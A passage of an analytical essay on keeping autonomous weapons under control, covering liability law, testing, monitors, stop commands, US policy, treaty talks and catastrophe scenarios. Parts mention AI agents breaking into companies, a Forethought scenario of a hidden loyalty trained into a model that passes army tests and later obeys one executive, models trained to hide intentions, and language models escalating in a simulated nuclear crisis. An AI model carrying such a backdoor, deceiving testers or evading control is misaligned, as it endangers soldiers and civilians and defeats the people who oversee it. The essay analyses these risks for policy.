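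Two less common analogies also fail. The law bans child soldiers mainly to protect children, and machines don't need that protection. Animals, like autonomous weapons, can act unpredictably and can't commit war crimes, but almost no law covers animals that fight. The only treaty provision she finds about animals in armed conflict bans attaching booby traps to them.

She also argues that analogies limit what lawmakers imagine. A dog, a soldier and a gun each have a single body, but an autonomous weapon could be a computer virus, or a network of sensors and drones in which no single part counts as a weapon that chooses targets. In a post on Just Security, she suggests a new treaty on "unconventional warfighters".

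Crootof and Roff disagree less than they appear to. Crootof asks whether existing law already covers these weapons, while Roff asks how people can control something that acts out of their sight. The way people train and certify animals can help with Roff's question, even if no treaty mentions those practices.

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objected more broadly that people choose an analogy for the feeling it creates and then treat it as evidence. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee that could tear its owner's face off could just as easily have chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a trained system could turn on people, but not that this is likely. He wants detailed arguments about how AI systems work.

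The Doberman illustrates his point well. People who warn about military robots compare them to Dobermans rather than guide dogs, which are also trained, because of the Doberman's reputation. The survey evidence does not suggest that Dobermans are unusually aggressive towards their owners.

Barnett's forecast is less persuasive than his advice about how to argue. He expected people to shape, inspect and select AI systems for roles in human society, and to oversee them more closely as their effects grew. He offered this as an illustration, not an argument, but it too rests on intuition about systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI shaped and inspected its agents, and they still broke into another company.

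### What the law on dangerous animals would imply

Someone who keeps an animal he knows is dangerous must usually pay for the harm it does, even if he was careful. Lawyers call the older form of this rule *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". If the rule were applied to weapons, an army that keeps a robot would be liable for the robot's attacks.

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* defines a dangerous species as one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or whose damage, if they cause any, is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. According to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, he would have to pay even if his elephant merely stumbled into something. The keeper of a dog or other domesticated animal is liable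 only if, among other conditions, he knew about the characteristic that made it dangerous.

American law makes a similar distinction. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials, owners are strictly liable for harm by wild animals. They are strictly liable for harm by other animals only if they know or have reason to know that the animal is abnormally dangerous for its kind. The traditional rule for dogs is known as "one free bite", but several states have abolished it, according to LawShelf, a legal education site.

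An armed robot is more like the tiger than the pet dog, since its owner knows from the start that it can kill. Under the stricter rule, an army could not excuse itself by saying the robot had never attacked a friend before. The narrower rule would also have more force for machines than for animals. An owner whose dog bites someone learns little about other dogs, but an army whose drone misidentifies a friendly vehicle because of the model it runs has reason to suspect every drone with that model. Courts have been slower to reason this way about animals. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a 2015 case from Washington state, the court declined to hold a ram's owner strictly liable on the ground that rams are more dangerous than other sheep.

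The main benefit of such a rule is that a civilian whose house was destroyed by a stray drone could claim compensation without proving that a programmer or commander had made a mistake. Crootof argues that under existing law, if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody is criminally liable for an autonomous weapon's serious violation of the law of war. Punishing the commander for something he could not predict would be unjust. She proposes making states strictly liable instead, which would compensate victims without treating an accident as a crime.

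Armies' rules for working dogs could supply the supervision that a compensation rule lacks. In *Non-human Combatants under International Humanitarian Law*, Chen (2023) uses armies' systems for supervising dogs and handlers as a guide to regulating autonomous weapons. She wants to avoid scapegoating operators who had no say in a weapon's design or deployment. A handler has usually had more chance to shape a dog's behaviour than an operator has had to shape a drone's.

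A robot's keeper is harder to identify than a dog's. The army owns the robot, but one company may have built it, another may have trained its model, and a third may have supplied its updates. A manufacturer may also know about a danger that the army doesn't, as the maker of the South African gun did. A rule that held only the army liable would give the manufacturer little reason to disclose such a danger.

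The rule would deal fairly well with capture. Under the English Act, a keeper is someone who owns an animal or has it in his possession. A person who abandons a dog remains its keeper until somebody else becomes its keeper, according to Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*. By analogy, an army that left an armed robot behind would be responsible for it until the enemy picked it up, and then the enemy would be responsible.

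The comparison fits remote takeover badly. A stranger can't take command of a dog from several kilometres away, so dog law has little need for a rule about it. An enemy who took over a robot this way would command it without owning or possessing it. The army would still count as its keeper and would have to pay for an attack its enemy had ordered. This might encourage armies to secure their radio links, but it would make the wrong side pay.

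If a robot attacked the army that owned it, the keeper and the victims would be on the same side, so any compensation for injured soldiers would come from their own government. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. Unless Congress made an exception, a keeper's liability rule would probably not help an American soldier shot by his own army's robot.

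## What can keep a deployed weapon under control?

Armies can test a weapon before they release it, restrict where it goes and what it attacks, have a person or a separate device check its decisions, and decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact. They can also build in a way to stop it after launch. Each measure works against only some dangers, and an enemy may be able to block a stop command or send one.

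### Testing before release

Testers run a weapon through simulations and range trials to find faulty parts, targets it misidentifies and goals its makers did not intend. They can test its defences against takeover only with attacks they have thought of.

Testers need many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a drone has a probability p of attacking its own side on any mission, the probability that it completes n independent missions without doing so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 missions without a failure. Even then, a fleet of 10,000 drones could average up to ten such attacks each time it flew. Few armies can afford 3,000 realistic flights, so they rely on simulation, and they should start counting again after a substantial change to the software.

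Long testing can also miss a condition nobody thought to include. In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters flying to Japan lost their navigation and other computer systems while crossing the International Date Line. Every aircraft had the same flaw. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii, which an unmanned formation might not have been able to do.

Testing should continue after a weapon is deployed, because the enemy and the surroundings change. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is partly reassuring because it means those teams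 had looked. It is more worrying that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in service, although ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon is also trying to shorten its reviews. A memo Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 covers weapons for shooting down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Delay is dangerous because enemy drones kill soldiers who are waiting for protection. But it can be hard to tell whether a use is the same. A system that is safe at an isolated desert outpost may be dangerous beside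 a busy airfield, where friendly aircraft descend all day.

### Limits on area, time, targets and ammunition

If an army can't be sure a weapon will recognise its own soldiers, it can try to keep the weapon away from them. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, carries a radar that lets it find vehicles by itself. Its crew can program it to ignore everything until it has flown past their own troops, and to accept targets only inside a set area. If it finds no targets there, it destroys itself.

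The German navy relied on cruder limits in the Second World War. Its T5 torpedo steered towards the sound of propellers but could not distinguish German ones from British ones, so it could home in on the submarine that had fired it. To prevent this, the torpedo armed only after running about 400 metres, and crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. Historians suspect that T5s nonetheless sank one or two of the U-boats that had fired them.

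Limits of this kind help against misidentification. They also reduce the damage if a drone has learned to attack the wrong vehicles, because it can reach only those inside its area. They do not stop an enemy who has gained enough control of the drone to change them. An area limit also doesn't protect a friendly unit that enters the area, and it fails if false satellite signals make the drone misjudge its position.

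A short time limit makes an area limit more reliable. At 30 km/h, a friendly column can travel 5 km in ten minutes but 180 km in six hours, so a commander can be much surer who will be in the area during the shorter period. Time limits are also hard for an enemy to defeat remotely, because a clock needs no outside signal and an empty battery ends a flight whatever the software does.

Limiting ammunition limits the damage a single machine can do. A drone with two bombs can't make more than two attacks. But the more harm each shot can do, the lower the limit has to be. By the defence minister's account, the South African gun fired no more than 20 shells, and it killed nine people. If a fleet shares a flaw, every machine in it could fire all its ammunition, so the possible damage grows with the size of the fleet.

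### Human approval and veto

A person who must approve each attack can catch a mistake before it kills anyone. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American drone that explodes on its target, watches through its camera and can call off the attack in the last seconds. This protects against misidentified targets and many kinds of wrong aim, but not against a disloyal operator or an enemy who has taken over the link.

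A veto is more useful when it physically interrupts the weapon. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft US policy on autonomous weapons, describes a key aboard American warships with the Aegis combat system. Turning it to the safe position stops the ship's missiles from launching, even if the computer sends a launch command. A software error can't easily override such a switch, but the crew can still fire by mistake. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, fired at friendly jets they had misidentified.

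Human approval loses much of its value when one person has to give it too often. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each sends an attack request every two minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds per request, with no breaks. That is probably too little time to do much more than accept what the drone reports. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute and still trusted the computer. In the off-switch game, too, asking a person helps only if that person is right often enough.

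In a statement carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not define "critical", so the assurance may not cover every decision. The April 2026 targeting doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious legal and moral dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

### Monitors that override the main controller

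An independent monitor is a simpler device or program that watches the main controller and takes over, or cuts the power, when the machine is about to cross a boundary. Engineers call the software version run-time assurance. It suits trained systems because the makers don't have to prove that the trained part will always behave well. They need confidence only in the monitor, which can be small enough to check thoroughly.

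Navies used mechanical monitors long before they had computers. Warships' guns have cut-outs that stop them from firing when the barrel points at the ship's own mast or deckhouse. The mast is always in the same place relative to the gun, so the device does not need to recognise anything. It does not protect neighbouring ships. In February 1991, by the usual account, the automatic Phalanx gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri but injured nobody.

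The device that might have saved the Tang works on the same principle. After the war, US submarine torpedoes carried protection against circular runs. A gyroscope tracks how far the torpedo has turned from its original course. If the torpedo has turned most of the way back, the device shuts down the motor or prevents the warhead from exploding. In 1944, American destroyers' Mark 15 torpedo reportedly already had collars that prevented circular runs, but the submarines' Mark 14 did not.

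There appear to be no public figures for how often these devices work. The US Navy has not confirmed the loss of any submarine to its own torpedo since the Tang, but its submarines have fired very few torpedoes in combat since 1945. The turn limit is also harder to set for homing torpedoes, because they have to turn to chase a target. If the limit is too tight, the torpedo will lose targets, and if it is too loose, the torpedo may come back at the submarine.

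The best-known modern monitor overrides a human pilot. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. It waits until almost the last moment because acting earlier would cause more false alarms, which would interfere with normal flying and might lead pilots to switch it off.

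A monitor can only enforce a boundary that its makers can express in measurements, such as height, heading or distance from a point. To enforce "do not fire at friendly soldiers", it would need a trained model of its own to recognise them. A wrong boundary is useless, as the HACMS red team showed with a vehicle whose designers had misjudged how quickly it could slow down. If the monitor and the controller use the same satellite receiver, one false signal gives both false readings.

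### When the link fails

Designers have to choose what a robot will do when it loses contact with its operator. It can circle and wait, fly home, land, destroy itself or carry on with the mission. Circling uses up fuel and may expose it to enemy fire. Landing may let the enemy capture it, and flying home brings an armed machine back towards its own people with nobody in control. Carrying on prevents jamming from stopping the mission, but removes the last chance to correct a mistake.

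The planned behaviour can fail. On 2 August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight from Maryland. As a safeguard, it was programmed to return to base if this happened, but a software fault prevented it from doing so. It flew about 37 km and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

When both the link and the planned behaviour fail, an army may have to shoot down its own machine. In September 2009 an American fighter shot down an armed Reaper drone that had stopped responding and was about to leave Afghan airspace. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotniks, a large combat drone, over eastern Ukraine. Analysts generally concluded that its operators had lost control of it. The wreck fell on Ukrainian-held ground, so shooting the drone down did not prevent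 its capture. This method is feasible for one big aircraft with a fighter nearby, but hardly for hundreds of small drones.

### Recall, disarming and self-destruction

A stop command can bring a weapon home, disarm it or destroy it. Recall saves the machine but depends on its navigation and flight controls, which may be the parts that have failed. Disarming needs fewer working parts, although a heavy drone can still injure people when it comes down. Destruction ends the flight and prevents the machine's capture, but the explosive charge is itself dangerous.

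Some weapons disable themselves without receiving a command, an idea that is well over a century old. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A drifting mine would sink a friendly ship as readily as an enemy one, so navies had a selfish reason to accept the rule.

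Land mines provide the best figures on how well such devices work. American forces can use aircraft or artillery to scatter mines that blow themselves up after a set period, usually 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine fails to blow itself up, its fuse still stops working once the battery runs down, as every battery eventually does.

The 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets minimum standards for the self-destruct mechanism and backup in anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If exactly 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 99% of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This calculation assumes that whatever stopped the first mechanism does not also affect the second.

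Self-destructing mines have failed more often in the field than tests suggested. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office examined their use in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon reported that only about 1 in 10,000 failed to destroy itself, which would have left about 12 duds among the roughly 118,000 mines that American forces used. But a clearance company found 1,977 duds in one sector of Kuwait, about 1.7% of all the mines used and more than 160 times the expected number. Flat batteries may have kept most of the duds from working as mines, but someone still had to find and remove the explosives. A designer who relies on a self-destruct device in a drone should expect a similar gap between failure rates in tests and in battle.

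### When a stop command is worth having

An enemy who learns how to send a weapon's stop command can use it to end an attack. An enemy who can't send the command may still be able to jam it, so that the weapon's owners can't stop the weapon themselves. Nuclear planners have faced the same problem. American missiles on test flights carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them, but operational nuclear missiles do not. In 1990 Sherman Frankel, an American physicist, proposed adding one in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The usual objection is that an enemy might obtain the codes and disarm the missiles in flight.

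A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that a weapon runs away on a mission, s the chance that the stop command works when its owners need it, and L the loss they avoid by stopping it. Let q be the chance that an enemy triggers the command, and C the cost of the lost mission. The command is worth having if

p × s × L > q × C

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.9, L is 1,000 and C is 20, with both losses given as multiples of the price of one drone. The left side is then 0.9. If the enemy has a 2% chance of triggering the command, the right side is 0.4, so the command is worth having. The two sides are equal when q is 4.5%, and above that the command isn't worth having.

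| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy triggers it on 2% of missions | 0.90 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Enemy triggers it on 5% of missions | 0.90 | 1.00 | No |
| 2%, and jamming blocks 60% of the owners' commands | 0.36 | 0.40 | No |
| 5%, but the drone only flies home, so C is 5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | Yes |

The last row shows a possible way to ease the dilemma. If a false command only sends the drone home, the enemy gains much less from sending it. A reversible stop can therefore be worth having even when a destructive one is not, though a reversible stop is less useful against a drone that can't navigate.

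The numbers are invented, and the real values are hard to estimate. L could be enormous if a runaway drone could hit a headquarters or start a war with a neutral country. C could be much larger than the value of one mission if a single stolen code stopped every drone in an attack. Designers can avoid that by giving each drone its own code, and they can use encryption to make forgery harder. These protections lower q but do nothing against jamming, which lowers s.

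Jamming can block an order to stop, so engineers can instead design a weapon that needs regular permission to continue and disarms itself if permission stops arriving. Its owners could then stop it even when no message gets through, but an enemy could also stop it by jamming. An army therefore has to decide whether it is worse for the weapon to continue when it should stop or to stop when it should continue. A drone hunting near friendly troops should probably stop if permission doesn't arrive. But if an interceptor is a ship's last defence against a missile, stopping could kill the crew.

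### What the US directive requires

US policy already recognises most of the dangers that could make a weapon strike its own side. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", its term for attacks on people or things that the operators did not mean to target. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive's list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and enemy infiltration of a supplier. The directive does not name a goal that a weapon acquired in training as a separate cause.

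The directive also requires designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". They must fit safeties, anti-tamper measures and software protection in proportion to the harm that could follow. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off. A weapon that depends on humans to select targets must not pick new ones by itself if its communications link fails.

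The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders may exercise by setting limits before launch. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Lawfare calls the idea of a ban a "widespread misperception" that exists even inside the Pentagon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons that use lethal force, once before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this approval. The exemption covers systems like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

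The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023, but Garamone (2023), writing for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*, said that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". The revision created a working group to handle reviews but, as Emmons reported for Lawfare, kept the same approval criteria. It also added the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which requires the ability to switch off deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, although it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes in place.

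On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 version is the latest known text. The memorandum also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with machines that change through updates, but they also give each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

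CSIS wants the update to adopt a broader definition that treats the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system, whereas Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to revise the existing definitions. The broader definition would cover software that directs many simple drones, even if no single drone counts as autonomous by itself.

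### The weapons-convention talks

No treaty yet sets specific rules for autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed at a review conference to continue their work for two more years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

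The result fell short of what most governments wanted. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

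Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. According to A News, it cited a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

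A ban on unpredictable weapons would most directly address the danger to a weapon's own side. A machine whose makers can't foresee its targets endangers soldiers as well as civilians. But negotiators would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow and how inspectors could measure it in a trained model. The mines protocol avoided this problem by limiting failure rates, which manufacturers can test. Similar limits might work for a drone's self-destruct device or its behaviour after losing its link, but choosing a test for its ability to recognise friendly forces would be much harder.

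InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. A group of governments did so in 1997, concluding a much stricter treaty that banned anti-personnel mines after they found the 1996 protocol too weak. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the main producers stayed out.

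### Can suppliers switch off military AI?

A supplier can most easily restrict a military AI system that runs on the supplier's own computers. The supplier can then refuse requests, change the model or end access, much as Starlink cut off Russian users in February 2026. Once a customer has its own copy on an isolated network or inside a drone, the contract may be the supplier's only way to restrict its use.

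This difference was central to a dispute that month between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading AI models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would put both civilians and American troops at risk. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

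Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, denied this in a court declaration in March. He said that the company had no remote kill switch and that its staff could not log in to military systems to change or shut down the model during an operation. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the military and its contractors run those systems and would be well placed to expose a false claim. The declaration did not rule out influence through later versions, which a company can train to refuse certain tasks before delivering them.

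OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own Pentagon agreement at the end of February. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software under its control, and not on devices at the edge of the network, where they might power autonomous weapons. This gives the company some ability to block a forbidden use, but not to stop a drone that is already flying with another supplier's model aboard.

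The June memorandum tries to remove such power from suppliers. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Material changes require the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* singles out the requirement that agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. It is unclear how the policy applies to safety software that runs in a company's own cloud and may block a request during an operation.

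There is a good security argument for the policy. If a company holds a stop command at its headquarters, a hacker or a disloyal employee there could disable many weapons at once. But the supplier may also be the first to discover a shared flaw, perhaps because another customer has reported it. Under the memorandum, it can warn the government and offer a correction, and officials must then decide whether to suspend the system. The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If suppliers may not act alone, the military needs people who watch its systems and have the authority to stop them. In the October audit, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would be watching theirs.

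## Could a loss of control over armed robots become a catastrophe?

A loss of control over armed robots could become a catastrophe if it affected a whole fleet at once, started a war or helped someone overthrow a government. Robots now in service would struggle to do damage on that scale by themselves, because they soon run out of fuel and ammunition. The danger is greater if people keep supplying machines that they no longer control, or that secretly serve someone else.

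### What separates an accident from a catastrophe

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three airmen, but Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that they did not change the course of the war. Soldiers realised that something was wrong and stopped firing. There is no agreed number of deaths at which an accident becomes a catastrophe, but a practical test is whether the army can stop the machines and carry on.

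Scharre judges a weapon by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before someone corrects it. He imagines the same fault causing several anti-radar weapons to mistake friendly objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the crew has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target because it destroys itself when it attacks. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles might fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it had no missiles left. If a person had to approve each launch, they could stop the drone after its first mistake.

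A runaway weapon can cause problems without firing. Scharre compares a weapon that ignores commands to a "mad guard dog", and credits the point to John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher. Soldiers have to stay away from such a weapon, so it blocks access to an area much as a minefield does. This use of the dog comparison is better than the popular one because it doesn't assume the weapon wants to attack its owner.

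The damage also depends on what weapons the machines carry and what forces are left to stop them. One nuclear warhead could kill more people than thousands of small drones. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An army can probably destroy its own robots if they provide a tenth of its firepower, but it may have too little left to do so if they provide most of it. Its air defences might also be slow to fire at drones that transmit the correct signal for friendly aircraft.

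### One flaw in 1,000 robots

An army is most vulnerable to weaknesses that all its machines share. Suppose two fleets have 1,000 robots each, and call a robot compromised if an enemy takes it over or a fault makes it attack its own side. In fleet A, each robot has a separate 1% chance of being compromised each year. In fleet B, there is a 1% chance each year that one shared flaw compromises all 1,000. Both fleets average ten compromised robots a year.

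| | Fleet A: separate weaknesses | Fleet B: one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | 10 robots | 10 robots |
| Loss in an ordinary year | 4 to 16 robots | None |
| Chance of losing more than 30 in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a year without losses | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 in the same year, at some point in 30 years | Practically zero | 26% |

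If the army can deal with 30 runaway robots at a time, fleet A will almost certainly never overwhelm it, but fleet B will in about one year in a hundred. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe.

Fleet B also gives less warning. Fleet A's accidents happen every year, so the army learns to expect them and can study their causes. Fleet B has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without an incident (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and its commanders might understandably mistake that record for proof of safety.

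An army could divide the fleet into four groups of 250, each with independently developed software and its own 1% yearly chance of total failure. The average loss would still be ten robots a year. The chance that at least one group failed in a given year would rise to almost 4%, but the chance that all four failed together would fall to one in 100 million. These figures hold only if the groups fail independently, and a satellite receiver common to all four could make them fail together.

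Scharre thinks human soldiers are naturally protected against mass failure, since thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. That is broadly right, although common training can also give people a shared flaw. For example, the Patriot crews had all learned to trust their computers.

The 1% figures are invented, and no army publishes the real ones. Actual fleets fall somewhere between A and B.

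### Machines that escalate before people can intervene

Military robots could cause a disaster for their makers by starting a war. Suppose two rival navies send autonomous drones to patrol the same strait. One drone mistakes a rival drone's turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drone fires back, and others join in. By the time the commanders understand what has happened, their navies may already be in a battle. Scharre warns that sending such a drone on patrol before any fighting has begun could amount to letting it decide whether to start hostilities.

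He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. The causes remain disputed, but according to the main analyses, automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators have since pursued measures that halt trading when prices drop too fast. More than 1,000 such halts took effect on one day in August 2015, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides' weapons in a war.

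People have had to dismiss many false warnings of nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet computer warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 missile alerts between 1977 and 1985 that the North American air defence command took to a second stage of evaluation. None was an attack. A machine that correctly dismissed 999 of every 1,000 alerts would still have treated about one of these as real.

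Language models that advise leaders might add to the danger. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which three models played opposing leaders. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The models controlled no real weapons and no lives were at stake, so this is weak evidence about how a real crisis would unfold, but it is still a reason not to let such a model choose a response without a person's approval.

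The main objection is that people care much less about losing a machine than about losing a crew. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2018) tested this by running the same kind of crisis with drones and with crewed aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that all three teams whose aircrew died approved military strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. Seven teams are too few to settle the matter, but a real case points the same way. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019, and The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) says a wider war was avoided because nobody was aboard. Even so, President Trump said he had called off retaliatory strikes only minutes beforehand, because the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

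This evidence is about people shooting down drones and doesn't cover drones killing people. If an autonomous drone sank a crewed patrol boat, the country that lost the boat would be in the same position as the teams that approved strikes. Trump also had time to change his mind, which leaders might not have if machines on both sides were already firing at each other.

Drones may also make clashes more common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that leaders will use force more readily when fewer of their own soldiers would die, and that small clashes between strong rivals could then escalate. Lin-Greenberg agrees that drones lead to more frequent use of force but finds that they limit escalation.

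Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on how much they increase the number of clashes and how much they reduce the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose a region has one clash a year, with a 2% chance of leading to war. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance for each to 0.5%, the yearly risk falls to about 1.5%. If they cut it only to 1%, the yearly risk rises to about 3%. Nobody has reliable figures for either change, particularly where machines decide when to fire.

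### Insiders and hidden loyalties

A robot that obeys its designer perfectly might still act against the state that bought it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country using that country's own weapons.

Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If robots replaced soldiers, plotters would need to control software instead of persuading people.

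Forethought describes several ways someone could gain control of a robot army. A head of state could use his position as commander-in-chief to demand robots that put his orders above the law. An executive at an AI company could have a hidden loyalty trained into a model so that it passes the army's tests and later obeys him. If AI systems did most of the company's research, he could tell them to build the same loyalty into every later model, possibly without any human colleague noticing. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could seize many robots at once, especially if the robots shared software. A group with advanced AI might also design and build its own robot army in secret.

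A hidden loyalty is a shared flaw that someone created on purpose. It is worse than fleet B's accidental flaw in one respect, because the designer can choose when it takes effect.

The strongest objection is that such a coup needs technology that armies don't have. Forethought accepts that AI would have to be far more capable than it was in April 2025, and that most of its scenarios also require an army that has widely deployed fully autonomous robots. Researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. Training a leading model to do this unnoticed would have been very difficult. AI has improved since, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into real systems. But no army has replaced most of its soldiers with robots. A plotter would still need officers, mechanics and drivers, and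 any of them could refuse or raise the alarm.

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that armies use several independent AI suppliers and that auditors inspect a model's internal workings and training data. Another proposal, training robots to refuse illegal orders, is harder to apply because the authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and a robot that wrongly refused an order in battle could get people killed.

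As another check, it proposes contracts that limit how a government may use a company's AI. The US memorandum of June 2026 instead limits suppliers' power over military AI. This makes it harder for a disloyal executive to interfere with the army's systems, but it could also remove an obstacle for a president who wanted to misuse them.

### Dependence on systems that nobody dares switch off

An army may be unable to use a working off-switch on its machines because switching them off would mean losing the battle. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary by Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how this could happen. Drone swarms attack too fast for people to respond, so the defenders automate their response, and the attackers then automate more of theirs. People can no longer check everything the systems do and are "forced to trust" them.

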